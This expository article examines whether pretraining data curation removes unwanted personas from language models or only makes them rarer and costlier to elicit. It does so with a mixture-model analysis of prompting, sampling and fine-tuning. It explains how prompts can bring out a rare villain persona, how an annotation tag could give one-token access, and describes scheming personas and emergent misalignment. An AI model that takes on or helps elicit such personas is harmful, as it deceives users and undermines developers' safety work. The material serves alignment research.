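# What pretraining data curation changes in a language model: which personas it can produce, how likely they are, and how much effort they take to reach

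## What is a persona in a language model, and how could training data change it?

In research on large language models, a persona is a consistent set of values, traits and style that a model's text can show, as if one speaker had written it. A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and a single model can produce many personas, such as a patient teacher, a conspiracy theorist or a villain in a thriller. The polite assistant in products such as ChatGPT or Claude is one of these personas. Developers have begun to edit the text that models learn from, a practice called corpus curation, in the hope of making that assistant safer. How much this editing changes the other personas is an open question.

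### Why predicting text means predicting people

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a passage, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, the model is given the beginning of a real document, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that penalty slightly smaller.

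This procedure rewards a model for working out who is writing, even though no part of it refers to authors. Suppose that happy and angry customers each write half of all kettle reviews, and that every review ends with "I will", followed by either "recommend" or "return". Happy customers write "recommend" 80% of the time, and angry ones 10%. A model that ignores the author can do no better than to put 45% on "recommend" every time, for an average penalty of about 0.69. A model that has inferred the customer's mood from the earlier sentences can put 80% on "recommend" for happy customers and 10% for angry ones, which lowers its average penalty to about 0.41.

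Nearly all ordinary prose offers gains of this sort. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about office politics that a version of Claude completed before it had any assistant training. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David wants, and who the implied author is. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama similarly requires modelling Obama, and continuing a forum thread requires modelling the people arguing in it.

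### The simulator view

The pseudonymous writer janus drew a general conclusion from this in the essay "Simulators". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus simulators*, the essay dates from September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. AI safety writers in the 2010s had compared imagined designs such as the oracle, an AI that answers a question and then waits for the next one. Janus argued that models like GPT, OpenAI's series of text predictors, fit none of those designs.

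Janus calls the network the simulator and the characters that appear in its text simulacra. Janus compares the network to a law of physics, which governs everything that happens but has no aims, though the people and other things it governs may have them. On this view, a lie or a threat in a model's output belongs to the character set up by the preceding text, rather than to the network. The same network will continue a different text with an honest character.

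A model's skill at prediction therefore doesn't limit the goals of the characters it can write. It can write a saint or a smuggler and need not resemble either. Testing a model under one prompt also tests only one character, so a harmless result doesn't show that the characters produced by other prompts will be harmless. However, Janus was mainly describing networks trained only on prediction, and commercial assistants receive further training.

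### From base model to assistant

Development starts with pretraining, the prediction exercise described above, on a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and conversation. The result is a base model, which can pass for an assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of one. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Many models then go through midtraining, which continues the same prediction exercise on a smaller, selected set of documents. Post-training then turns the base model into a product. Developers train it on sample dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and they reward it for good results (reinforcement learning).

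Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this sequence on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Pretraining used about 500 billion tokens, midtraining used 50 billion, and post-training used about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic argue that post-training selects and refines one of the personas the base model has learned. In their formal account, pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about what "the Assistant" is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses that would have predicted the approved answer and taking it from those that would have predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution,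 so chance and the content of the conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears. They do not claim the idea is original, and they list janus among their predecessors.

Betley and colleagues trained models to insert security holes into answers to ordinary coding requests, and the models then talked about harming people and taking over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This result is less strange if training examples are evidence about a character, since someone who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same answers are no longer evidence of malice, and the broad hostility does not appear.

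We should be a little wary of how well this account fits. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than saboteurs, so if the models had stayed friendly, a defender of the account could perhaps have claimed that result too. Another experiment by the same group leaves less room for this. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, even describing a United States with 38 states. It is hard to think of a modern population that uses such names, so the account could not as easily have explained models that kept answering as if they were living in the present.

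Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of German answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Documents *about* an AI had changed how the model played that AI. Curating a corpus to shape an assistant's character relies on this effect.

It is still unclear whether personas explain everything an assistant does. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the same ideas, adds that this explanation may become less accurate as post-training grows, and post-training grew substantially in 2025.

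### The worry about stories of dangerous AI

If descriptions of AI shape how a model plays an AI, then it matters that many descriptions already in the corpus show machines that lie to their makers, resist shutdown or seize power. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, called this worry self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. Under Turner's hypothesis, a model learns from its corpus that AIs deceive people, learns in post-training that it is an AI, and so predicts deceptive behavior from itself. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

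Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, including a private thought about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. The example suggests that the model draws on such writing when the text calls for an AI with a secret. It is weak evidence that the model would bring up a secret unprompted, since the researchers wrote the mention of a secret goal themselves.

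The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how advanced AI might go wrong, is sceptical of this concern. It argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything it writes adds very little to the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs and the millions about good and bad people. If the concern turns out to be serious, the group adds, the remedy is to clean the training data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop writing about AI alignment.

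One more story would probably change little, but a developer controls the whole corpus, and the amounts needed to matter may be modest. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, the share of test scenarios in which their base models chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. Those documents made up about 1% of the midtraining text. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI raised the share. Post-training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

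### Ways of editing a corpus

Adding documents is one of several things that a developer can do about the problem:

- Filtering takes documents out. Tice and colleagues also trained models on a corpus from which a keyword list had removed most mentions of AI, and with them nearly all the unfavourable ones. The list caught about 9% of the pretraining documents, and the team filled the gap with other documents from the same corpus.
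- Rewriting keeps the subject of a document and changes its treatment. A forum thread full of insults might become an account of the thread that reports what people said and explains why it was cruel.
- Annotating leaves the text alone and attaches a label to it. A developer could put the same tag in front of every story about a treacherous AI, so that the model learns to expect treachery after the tag, and then never use the tag in the finished product.
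- Adding supplies what the corpus lacks. Marks and colleagues recommend stories in which AIs behave admirably, either mixed into pretraining or kept for a separate midtraining phase, as Anthropic has done. They think this matters most for traits that fiction seldom gives its characters, such as being at ease with getting switched off.

Filtering makes sense if a model is better off not training on bad examples, while rewriting and annotating make sense if it can learn the right thing from them. A model trained on a filtered corpus may also have little idea of how an AI should act when the stakes are high, and it can learn this from added documents.

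### What editing might leave in place

Suppose a developer took this curation as far as possible and built a corpus that portrays AIs as honest and either omits accounts of treacherous AIs or attaches warnings to them. On one view, a model trained on this corpus would write in the voice of a scheming machine less often, but it would still be able to. The corpus would still describe ambition, resentment and lying in humans, and it would still describe machines. Someone could get the model to combine these into a scheming machine, though with more effort than before. On this view, curation rarely removes a persona from a model and mostly changes how much effort it takes to reach.

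Testing that claim requires distinguishing three things that talk of "removing" a bad persona conflates: whether the model can produce the persona at all, how likely the persona is to appear when nobody asks for it, and how much effort it takes to bring out.

A language model trained on curated data is somewhat like a hotel pianist whose teacher disliked a certain drinking song and kept it from her throughout her training, so that she has heard it perhaps twice. She can probably play a rough version, because she knows a hundred songs built from the same chords, but she will almost never play it on an evening without requests. The effort needed to get her to play it depends on who wants to hear it and what they are able to do. One guest might hum the opening bars, while another might come back every night for a year hoping to hear it. The hotel's owner could send her for lessons until she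 plays little else. These correspond roughly to prompting a model for a persona, sampling from the model repeatedly, and retraining it, which anyone can do once a developer has published its parameters.

The teacher's efforts clearly made the song rare. They may have done very little to stop a guest from prompting it by humming, since the student can still remember a song within a few notes even if she never plays it unprompted. They may have made it harder for the owner to bring the song back through lessons, if the student now needs ten instead of two, though an owner with money will hardly notice the difference. If the teacher only wanted quiet evenings in the bar, these limits don't matter.

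## How are availability, likelihood and effort defined, and how are they related?

A simple probability model gives exact meanings to availability, likelihood and effort, and it shows how a change in one affects the others. Imagine that a language model, before writing a passage, draws one persona at random and then writes the whole passage as that persona. No such draw takes place inside the network, but the network may assign the same probabilities to passages as if it did. Call the unwanted persona V, for villain, and lump all the other personas together as R, for the rest. If the draw gives V with probability p, then the probability of any passage is

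P(passage) = p × V(passage) + (1 − p) × R(passage)

where V(passage) is the probability of that passage when the villain writes, and R(passage) is its probability when one of the others does.

The prior mass of the villain V, written p, measures how likely V is in a given default context. The context has to be specified because a base model has one value of p when it starts from a blank page and another when it starts from the opening of a customer-service chat. A persona is available, or in the model's support, if its p is greater than zero. Effort, or elicitation cost, is the least that someone has to do to make V the dominant voice. Its unit depends on the access channel, which is how that person acts on the model. For example, effort is counted in tokens for writing prompts and in attempts for asking the same question repeatedly. A persona with a tiny p counts as available even though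 that may not matter to anyone, so it often helps to ask instead about practical support, which is the set of personas that someone can reach within a stated budget.

If every training sequence comes from a hidden source picked at random, the predictor with the lowest possible average penalty is a mixture over those sources, and each new token changes the sources' weights. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the latent posterior model. The posterior is the set of weights after the model has read some text. The description is exact only for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect training.

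Real networks can come close to the ideal mixture on small problems. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on 12.8 million synthetic prompts from several families of prediction task. The transformer's outputs matched the ideal mixture's, and its error due to uncertainty about which family a prompt came from shrank quickly as the prompt got longer.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply the same picture to people, treating the hidden source as a speaker with particular emotions, beliefs and goals. They reasoned that a model that has learned the real mixture of speakers should predict human replies about as well as its own, and this was nearly true of base models. After post-training, the same models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less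 well. Kang and colleagues conclude that a simple mixture no longer describes these models, partly because post-training gives them one voice that depends little on the context. This conflicts with the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a distribution survives post-training. On either account, the mixture describes base models better than finished assistants.

### How a context shifts the odds

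Let the model read a context of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. The probability that the draw gave V and that V then wrote this context is

p × V(x₁) × V(x₂) × … × V(xₙ)

where V(xᵢ) is short for the probability that V would write token xᵢ after all the tokens before it. The matching probability for the other personas is

(1 − p) × R(x₁) × R(x₂) × … × R(xₙ).

Dividing the villain's product by the other one gives the odds that V is the author. Taking logarithms then turns the products into sums:

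log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(V(x₁) / R(x₁)) + … + log(V(xₙ) / R(xₙ)).

The corpus and the default context set the starting log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and each token of the prompt adds its log-likelihood ratio. If the villain would write "pathetic" at a given position with probability 0.3%, and the others with probability 0.1%, the word triples the odds and adds about 1.1 to the log-odds. A word like "the" has nearly the same probability under both, so it adds almost nothing. A kind word is less likely from the villain than from the others, so it lowers the log-odds.

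Text that V would typically write favours V on average, though single words may not. The average gain per token is the evidence rate, d. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In the language of information theory, d is the KL divergence of V from R per token. After n tokens of typical villain text, the log-odds are therefore about log(p / (1 − p)) + nd. Even odds correspond to log-odds of zero, which the prompt reaches when

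n ≈ log((1 − p) / p) / d.

This is an average, and a particular passage can fall short if it happens to contain little that gives the villain away.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports possible evidence of this process in a real model. The experiment measured the model's penalty on text written in the voice of some role, where a higher penalty means the model gave the text a lower probability. It did this once after a prompt that set up the role and once after the default prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average penalty was two to three times higher with the default prompt than with the role prompt. The gap had narrowed considerably by token 80, as expected if the weight was moving from the Assistant to the role. However, a model also adapts to a passage's topic and vocabulary as it reads, whoever the author is, which may explain some of the narrowing.

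Treating d as constant probably makes prompting look easier than it is. R covers many personas, and a few menacing lines will rule out the patient teachers much sooner than the thriller writers and angry teenagers. Once only personas that sound a lot like V remain, each additional token provides less evidence to distinguish V from them.

### A theorem about prompting

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a mixture of this kind to prove that some prompt will always bring out a behaviour that training has only made rare. They split the model's distribution into an ill-behaved component with weight α, which plays the role of p, and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α. A scoring function rates every sentence between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem has three conditions:

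- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component scores γ or lower on average, where γ is a negative number, whatever prompt comes before.
- The components are distinguishable. After any number of sentences sampled from the ill-behaved component, the next such sentence still favours it by more than β nats on average.

Under these conditions, for any small number ε there is a prompt after which the whole model scores below γ + ε on average. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is

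(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The α term is nearly the same as the formula for even odds, but it counts sentences instead of tokens. The other two terms give the extra sentences needed to go from even odds to near certainty, and they don't depend on how rare the behaviour was. If β is 1 and ε is 0.1, they add about 3.7 sentences.

The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from the ill-behaved component, so the prompt doesn't have to be cleverly designed. Wolf and colleagues also work out how much longer the prompt must be to overcome several defences. A fixed opening instruction to behave well adds evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own polite refusals during a conversation have the same effect. If a developer samples many answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt length the attacker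 needs grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. With β equal to 1, choosing the best of 100 answers adds fewer than five sentences to the prompt.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result without referring to good or bad behaviour. If an ideal predictor gave a task positive probability in training, some sequence of tokens will make it predict almost as well as if it had known the task from the start.

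This does not prove that a given commercial model will misbehave after a prompt of a given length. The mixture itself assumes very little, because any distribution over text can be written as a weighted sum of two others. The strong assumptions are that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt and that its sentences never stop being informative. Nobody can extract that component from a real network to check these assumptions. In their experiments on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, so their estimates of α and β describe that copy.

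The theorem's score also depends only on the next sentence, so a model that insults the user and then apologises would count as misaligned, though it is very different from a model that pursues a harmful plan over many pages. The prompt length is an upper bound, so shorter prompts may work, and a developer can't treat it as the minimum an attacker will need. Experiments are needed to show how closely real jailbreaks follow the formula.

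### Why the shortest prompt may not sound like the persona

The best prompt for summoning a persona can differ from what that persona would write. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a predictor trained on sequences of coin flips. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The best prompt for making the predictor behave as if it had the 70% coin is all heads, even though that coin produces only seven heads in every ten flips on average.

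This is because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Seven heads and three tails bring the odds to about 340 to 1, and ten heads bring them to about 276,000 to 1. Yet the 70% coin produces ten heads in ten flips less than 3% of the time. The best prompt contains whatever the target is most likely to produce relative to the alternatives, which need not be what the target usually produces. The best prompt would also change if the predictor had learned from a different pair of coins, so finding it requires knowing about the rest of the training distribution, which is usually secret for a commercial model.

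Wenliang and colleagues found the same thing in a less trivial setting. They trained predictors on the play of agents with different levels of skill, who had to discover which of two slot machines paid better, and then searched for the short prompt that would make a predictor play best. Demonstrations by the expert agent did worse than the optimal prompt, which reached the same return with a quarter of the length. They did worse even than a handmade prompt that never explored. The researchers also tried prompts for positive and negative film reviews on language models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and the best prompt did not always share the sentiment of the reviews it was meant to produce. They warn that binary sequences drastically simplify language and support no definite claims about large models.

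For personas, log((1 − p) / p) / d therefore overstates how much a skilled attacker has to write, because d is an average over typical villain text, which consists mostly of words anyone might use. A title such as "Diary of a poisoner" gives far more evidence per token. If an attacker finds text that provides 0.5 nats of evidence per token instead of 0.05, the prompt needs only a tenth as many tokens.

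In the coin experiments of Genewein and colleagues, six tuned vectors fed directly into the network worked better than the best possible sequence of six ordinary tokens. These vectors don't correspond to words, so an attacker needs direct access to the network's inputs to use them. This is one reason to measure effort separately for each access channel.

Prompt length also doesn't measure the work of finding the prompt. In the coin experiments, Wenliang and colleagues could try every possible prompt, but they still often failed to identify the best one from a limited set of examples. The work of searching can also depend on p differently than prompt length does. For instance, the method of Baker and colleagues starts by having the model write thousands of passages without a prompt, which serve as samples of what the model might be. In one check they drew 5,000. If the villain had a prior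 mass of 1%, a sample of that size would contain about 50 villains, but at 0.01% it would more likely than not contain none. The method would then have no example of the villain to steer towards, even though a prompt of moderate length would still work. So far Baker and colleagues have applied the method only to toy sequence models.

### One edit to the corpus, measured in four ways

An example that applies the mixture model to invented numbers shows how much the access channel matters. Suppose a developer curates the corpus so that the villain's prior mass falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the evidence rate stays at 0.05 nats per token.

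| Quantity | Formula | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default frequency | p | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times rarer |
| Expected number of samples until the villain appears | 1/p | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times more |
| Tokens of typical text to reach even odds | log((1 − p)/p) / d | 92 | 184 | twice as many |
| KL divergence needed to select the villain | log(1/p) | 4.6 nats | 9.2 nats | twice as much |

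An ordinary user who isn't looking for the villain will now meet it a hundred times less often. Someone who resamples until it appears will need a hundred times as many samples on average, but someone who writes a prompt to elicit it will need only about 92 more tokens, or a short paragraph. Prompting takes less extra effort because each token that provides 0.05 nats of evidence multiplies the odds by about 1.05, so 92 of them multiply the odds by about 100. A failed sample doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed.

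An attacker can also combine the channels. Giving the curated model 92 tokens of typical villain text raises the villain's probability back to about 1%, its level before curation, and about 100 samples are then enough.

The last row of the table applies to someone who can change the model's weights and wants it to write as V every time. KL divergence measures how far such a model would be from the original, and it comes to log(1/p) if the texts of V and R hardly overlap. Log(1/p) is also the most extra penalty, in nats, that an ideal learner reading V's writing can accumulate compared with a model that was V all along, because the mixture gives every passage at least p times the probability that V gives it. On this account, telling the learner which persona is wanted takes only 9.2 nats of information, or about 13 bits.

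Researchers can measure a similar quantity in real fine-tuning runs, even though fine-tuning isn't ideal learning. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example. They then subtract the finished model's loss on the same number of new examples. The difference is the amount of information the model has learned and can reuse, in nats or bits.

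One of their toy examples shows how little data a selection may take. A learner considers m rules equally likely and sees an example that fits only one of them. This example removes log m of uncertainty, which is 4.6 nats for 100 rules and 9.2 nats for 10,000. Going from 100 rules to 10,000 doubles the uncertainty, but the learner still needs only one example. Someone fine-tuning the model might therefore not notice that curation had made a persona a hundred times rarer.

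Some experiments on capabilities suggest the same thing. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance, if the model already has the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures effort in parameters instead, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap. However, a villain persona that has to stay in character across many topics may take more effort to reach than a skill that shows up in one kind of question.

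Whether curation has "removed" the villain depends on the budget as well as the channel. The edit moves the villain outside practical support for an attacker with room for 150 tokens of typical text, but not for one with room for 1,000. A team that counts bad answers in ordinary use can therefore judge the edit a great success while a team that tries to break the model with prompts judges it a failure, even though both have measured correctly.

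### Is effort only likelihood under another name?

For repeated sampling, elicitation effort adds no information beyond a persona's prior probability. If a persona appears with probability p in each sample, the expected number of samples needed to reach it is 1/p, so rarer personas take more samples, and a developer who knows one of these numbers can calculate the other.

It is wrong for prompting, because the length of the prompt also depends on d. Suppose three personas each have a prior mass of 0.01%, so they would appear equally often by default. The first is a ranting villain whose text gives 0.5 nats of evidence per token, so about 18 tokens bring it to even odds. The second is a quieter villain whose text gives 0.05 nats per token, so it takes about 184. The third is a schemer that writes exactly like a helpful assistant until it sees a chance to act. Its ordinary text carries no evidence,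 so d is zero and no amount of that text will raise its odds. To bring it out, a prompt has to describe a chance to act.

Curation can change d as well as p, and the two changes may have opposite effects on prompt length. A filter might remove most of the villains in a corpus, including all the subtle ones, and leave only cartoonish ones. The villain the model learns would then be rarer but easier to recognise from a few words. If p fell from 1% to 0.01% while d doubled from 0.05 to 0.1, the prompt would still have to be about 92 tokens long. If d rose to 0.2 instead, about 46 tokens would be enough, so the curated model would need a shorter prompt than the original to produce the villain.

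Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this trade-off in post-training. With their stand-in for the ill-behaved component, the evidence per sentence was about five times higher for a chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Their result doesn't show that editing a corpus would have the same effect.

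Rewriting could have the opposite effect. If calm reports now quote the insults that used to appear only in hostile forum threads, an insult is weaker evidence that the writer is hostile. This lowers d, so an attacker has to write more, even if p has hardly changed.

Annotation is the clearest case. If 99% of villainous documents begin with a special tag that appears before only one in a million other documents, the tag alone provides 13.8 nats of evidence for a villain. For a villain with a prior mass of 0.01%, that raises the odds from 9,999 to 1 against to 99 to 1 in favour. The model may behave very well by default, but anyone who learns the tag and can type it needs only one token to reach the villain.

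### What happens at zero

If p is exactly zero, the starting log-odds are minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can raise them. The expected number of samples and the KL divergence are also infinite. A prompt can reweight the personas in the mixture, but it can't add a new one.

Genewein and colleagues qualify this limit. Prompting an ideal predictor fails when the target had no probability in training and also requires behaviour substantially different from anything the predictor has learned. A predictor that never saw a coin with a bias of exactly 0.37 in training will still handle one easily if it has seen coins of every other bias. Similarly, a villain that a filter removed from the corpus may lie between characters that remain, and then p was not really zero.

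When p is zero, changing the weights can still work, because training can teach the model something new. The effort then depends on how much the model has to learn, not on log(1/p). Genewein and colleagues saw a related limit when they trained networks on coins with every possible bias, then tried to get them to predict an even mixture of two particular coins. Prompts failed because they tend to narrow a predictor down to a single coin, and even tuned input vectors did not fully succeed. Adjusting the weights could solve the problem.

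Another toy model by Donoway and colleagues suggests how many more examples a learner can need to learn something new than to select something it already knows. If a task involves 100 separate concepts, and the learner has to see each at least once in examples that arrive at random, it will need about 520 examples on average. To select a rule it already knows, it may need only one. The exact ratio means little, because Donoway and colleagues chose these assumptions to make the calculation easy. But if curation had removed a persona, a model should make little progress from the first few examples and need broad coverage to learn it, whereas a persona that curation had only made rare should come back almost immediately.

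## Can curation remove a persona altogether?

Strictly speaking, no edit to a corpus can bring the probability of a villain's text down to zero. To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂ and so on into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability. So does every passage, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Some products discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probability to zero, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch that off.

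A nonzero probability of producing a villain's text is little evidence that a model has a villain persona. Even an untrained network that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would produce any given threatening letter of 100 tokens about once in 10^450 attempts. In the mixture model, the other personas give every villainous passage a small probability even when the villain's prior mass is zero. If the model has the persona, the first half of a villain's speech makes the second half much more likely; otherwise the second half stays nearly as improbable as the first.

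The useful question is therefore whether the persona is within practical support. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of this for prompting. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses a persona. The persona is ε-inaccessible if the expected score is at most ε for every system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that requests the persona and every question whose answer could express it. Even this definition doesn't rule out every way of reaching the persona. With ε at 0.01, an answer fully in character could still appear once in every hundred samples, so someone willing to resample would soon find it.

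### Willingness and knowledge

A poisoner needs both a disposition, the willingness to kill a guest, and a competence, the knowledge of which substance will do it. A dangerous persona may need both, but a model learns them from its corpus in different ways.

Competence is easier to withhold than willingness to deceive. Nobody can work out the growing conditions of a particular bacterium from general reading, and the documents that give them are fairly rare and use recognisable words. A developer can look for those documents and leave them out, as Deep Ignorance did with dangerous biology. Willingness to deceive, by contrast, takes one sentence to describe, and examples of it appear in novels, court reports, histories and advice columns. Even the mild story of David's lukewarm reference for Linda shows a man hiding his motive.

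The distinction isn't sharp, since lying well is partly a skill. A good liar has to keep track of what the listener believes and stay consistent for many pages. Filtering out that skill would be difficult, though, because a model also needs it to write about a surprise party or explain a misunderstanding.

### Would a villain survive an ideal corpus?

Even if a developer could rewrite the whole corpus to remove all approval of lying, it would still have to include descriptions of liars. A text that condemns a fraud has to describe what the fraudster told his victims, what he knew at the time and what he gained, and a useful warning about a scam quotes it. A model trained on this corpus would learn how deceivers talk, as well as that decent people disapprove of them.

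A stricter developer could remove every liar from the corpus, including those the text condemns. The corpus would still contain people who say false things by mistake, people who want something from others and people who keep secrets for kind reasons. A model can perhaps combine these into a character who says false things on purpose to get what he wants. Real filters leave far more in the corpus. For example, Tice and colleagues used a keyword list to remove mentions of AI, which left the human liars in.

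One argument that curation can remove a persona altogether is that a model can only combine parts it has learned. A model trained only on chess games will not threaten or flatter anyone, whatever the prompt. There may be a corpus, broader than chess games but narrower than the modern web, that teaches a model to answer questions without teaching it what deceit looks like. Even if a model trained on that corpus could construct a liar from the parts it had learned, the result might be crude, with a story that stops being believable after a few lines.

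The first argument seems stronger for any corpus that someone would want to build an assistant from. People ask assistants questions such as whether an email is a scam or whether a business partner is cheating them, and a model that has never read about deceit would be bad at answering them. The second argument works best for corpora too narrow to produce a useful assistant. It may still hold for more unusual dispositions, such as a machine's wish to survive, which depend on a smaller set of texts.

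### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date, usually to test forecasts without hindsight. These projects show what a model can't do when a large part of the world is missing from its corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of pre-1918 Polish, lists several of them, including the Ranke-4B models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

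*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues described historical events to the models and asked what each event was and when it took place. Under their looser standard, an answer was correct if it added accurate information to the description in the question. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, talkie answered correctly for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it.

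Before the tuning, talkie managed 8.8% of the earlier events and 0.3% of the later ones. The tuning raised the score for the earlier events by 44.5 points and the score for the later ones by 0.6 points. The model had apparently learned much of the earlier history and only needed help to express it, whereas its knowledge of the later events seems to have been absent. The scores from before the tuning didn't reveal this difference, because both were low. The smaller TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues trained on text from before 1914, is weaker evidence, because its best version managed only about 20% of the earlier events.

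In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested a skill instead of facts. They gave models trained on old text a set of Python programming problems, with several working programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes text by moving each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly with scale, so a larger one might solve more problems from the same examples.

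Turning good advice into bad advice may be more like changing that plus sign than like learning to program. A model that can predict what an honest doctor would recommend has most of what it needs to recommend the opposite. This is only an analogy, and the old-text models can't confirm it. Those experiments restricted what the models could learn about the world but did little to restrict the kinds of people they could imitate, because old text is full of villains. TypewriterLM's corpus includes 39 million tokens of trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its period and can produce offensive text.

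They also show how hard it is to keep anything out completely. A date is about as simple as a filtering rule can be, and Levine and colleagues added a classifier to detect anachronisms, yet talkie can still give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after 1945. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials that the library catalogue had dated by the year each series began. They add that modern social values may have leaked in too, which would be hard to detect because someone would have to elicit and judge specific answers. A developer who wants to filter out a disposition faces the same difficulty and has no dates to filter by.

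Restricting the corpus also seems to reduce a model's ability, though how much is unclear. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model that had the same architecture and the same amount of training, but on modern web text. The modern model did better on average, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. Bad scans may explain part of the rest. In a separate test with equal compute, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions.

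### What no prompt can reach

Genewein and colleagues' work on ideal predictors helps explain why prompting enabled talkie to make only small changes. Such a predictor's next-token probability is an average over the sources it has learned, weighted according to the prompt, so it can't exceed the highest probability given by any source. If every source gives the right next step of a laboratory procedure a probability below one in a million, the predictor does too, whatever the prompt. One source may be good at copying and adapting what it has just read, which is presumably how the example programs helped talkie. An attacker can use this too, but only if they already have the missing knowledge and put it in the prompt.

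Genewein and colleagues call such targets substantially novel and admit that it is hard to say what counts as novel for a large commercial model. Their experiments don't test this case. They cite as evidence Petrov and colleagues, who found that tuned prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach tasks that need new patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates one token to another.

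They did prove and test a limit on mixtures. Their target was a coin that is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of heads and keeps the same bias for the whole sequence. If a predictor has learned from coins of every bias, all equally likely, then after a prompt with k heads in n flips, its beliefs about the bias have a single peak at k/n and a variance of at most 1/(4n). Longer prompts make the peak narrower, but no prompt can produce the two peaks, at 20% and 80%, that the target requires.

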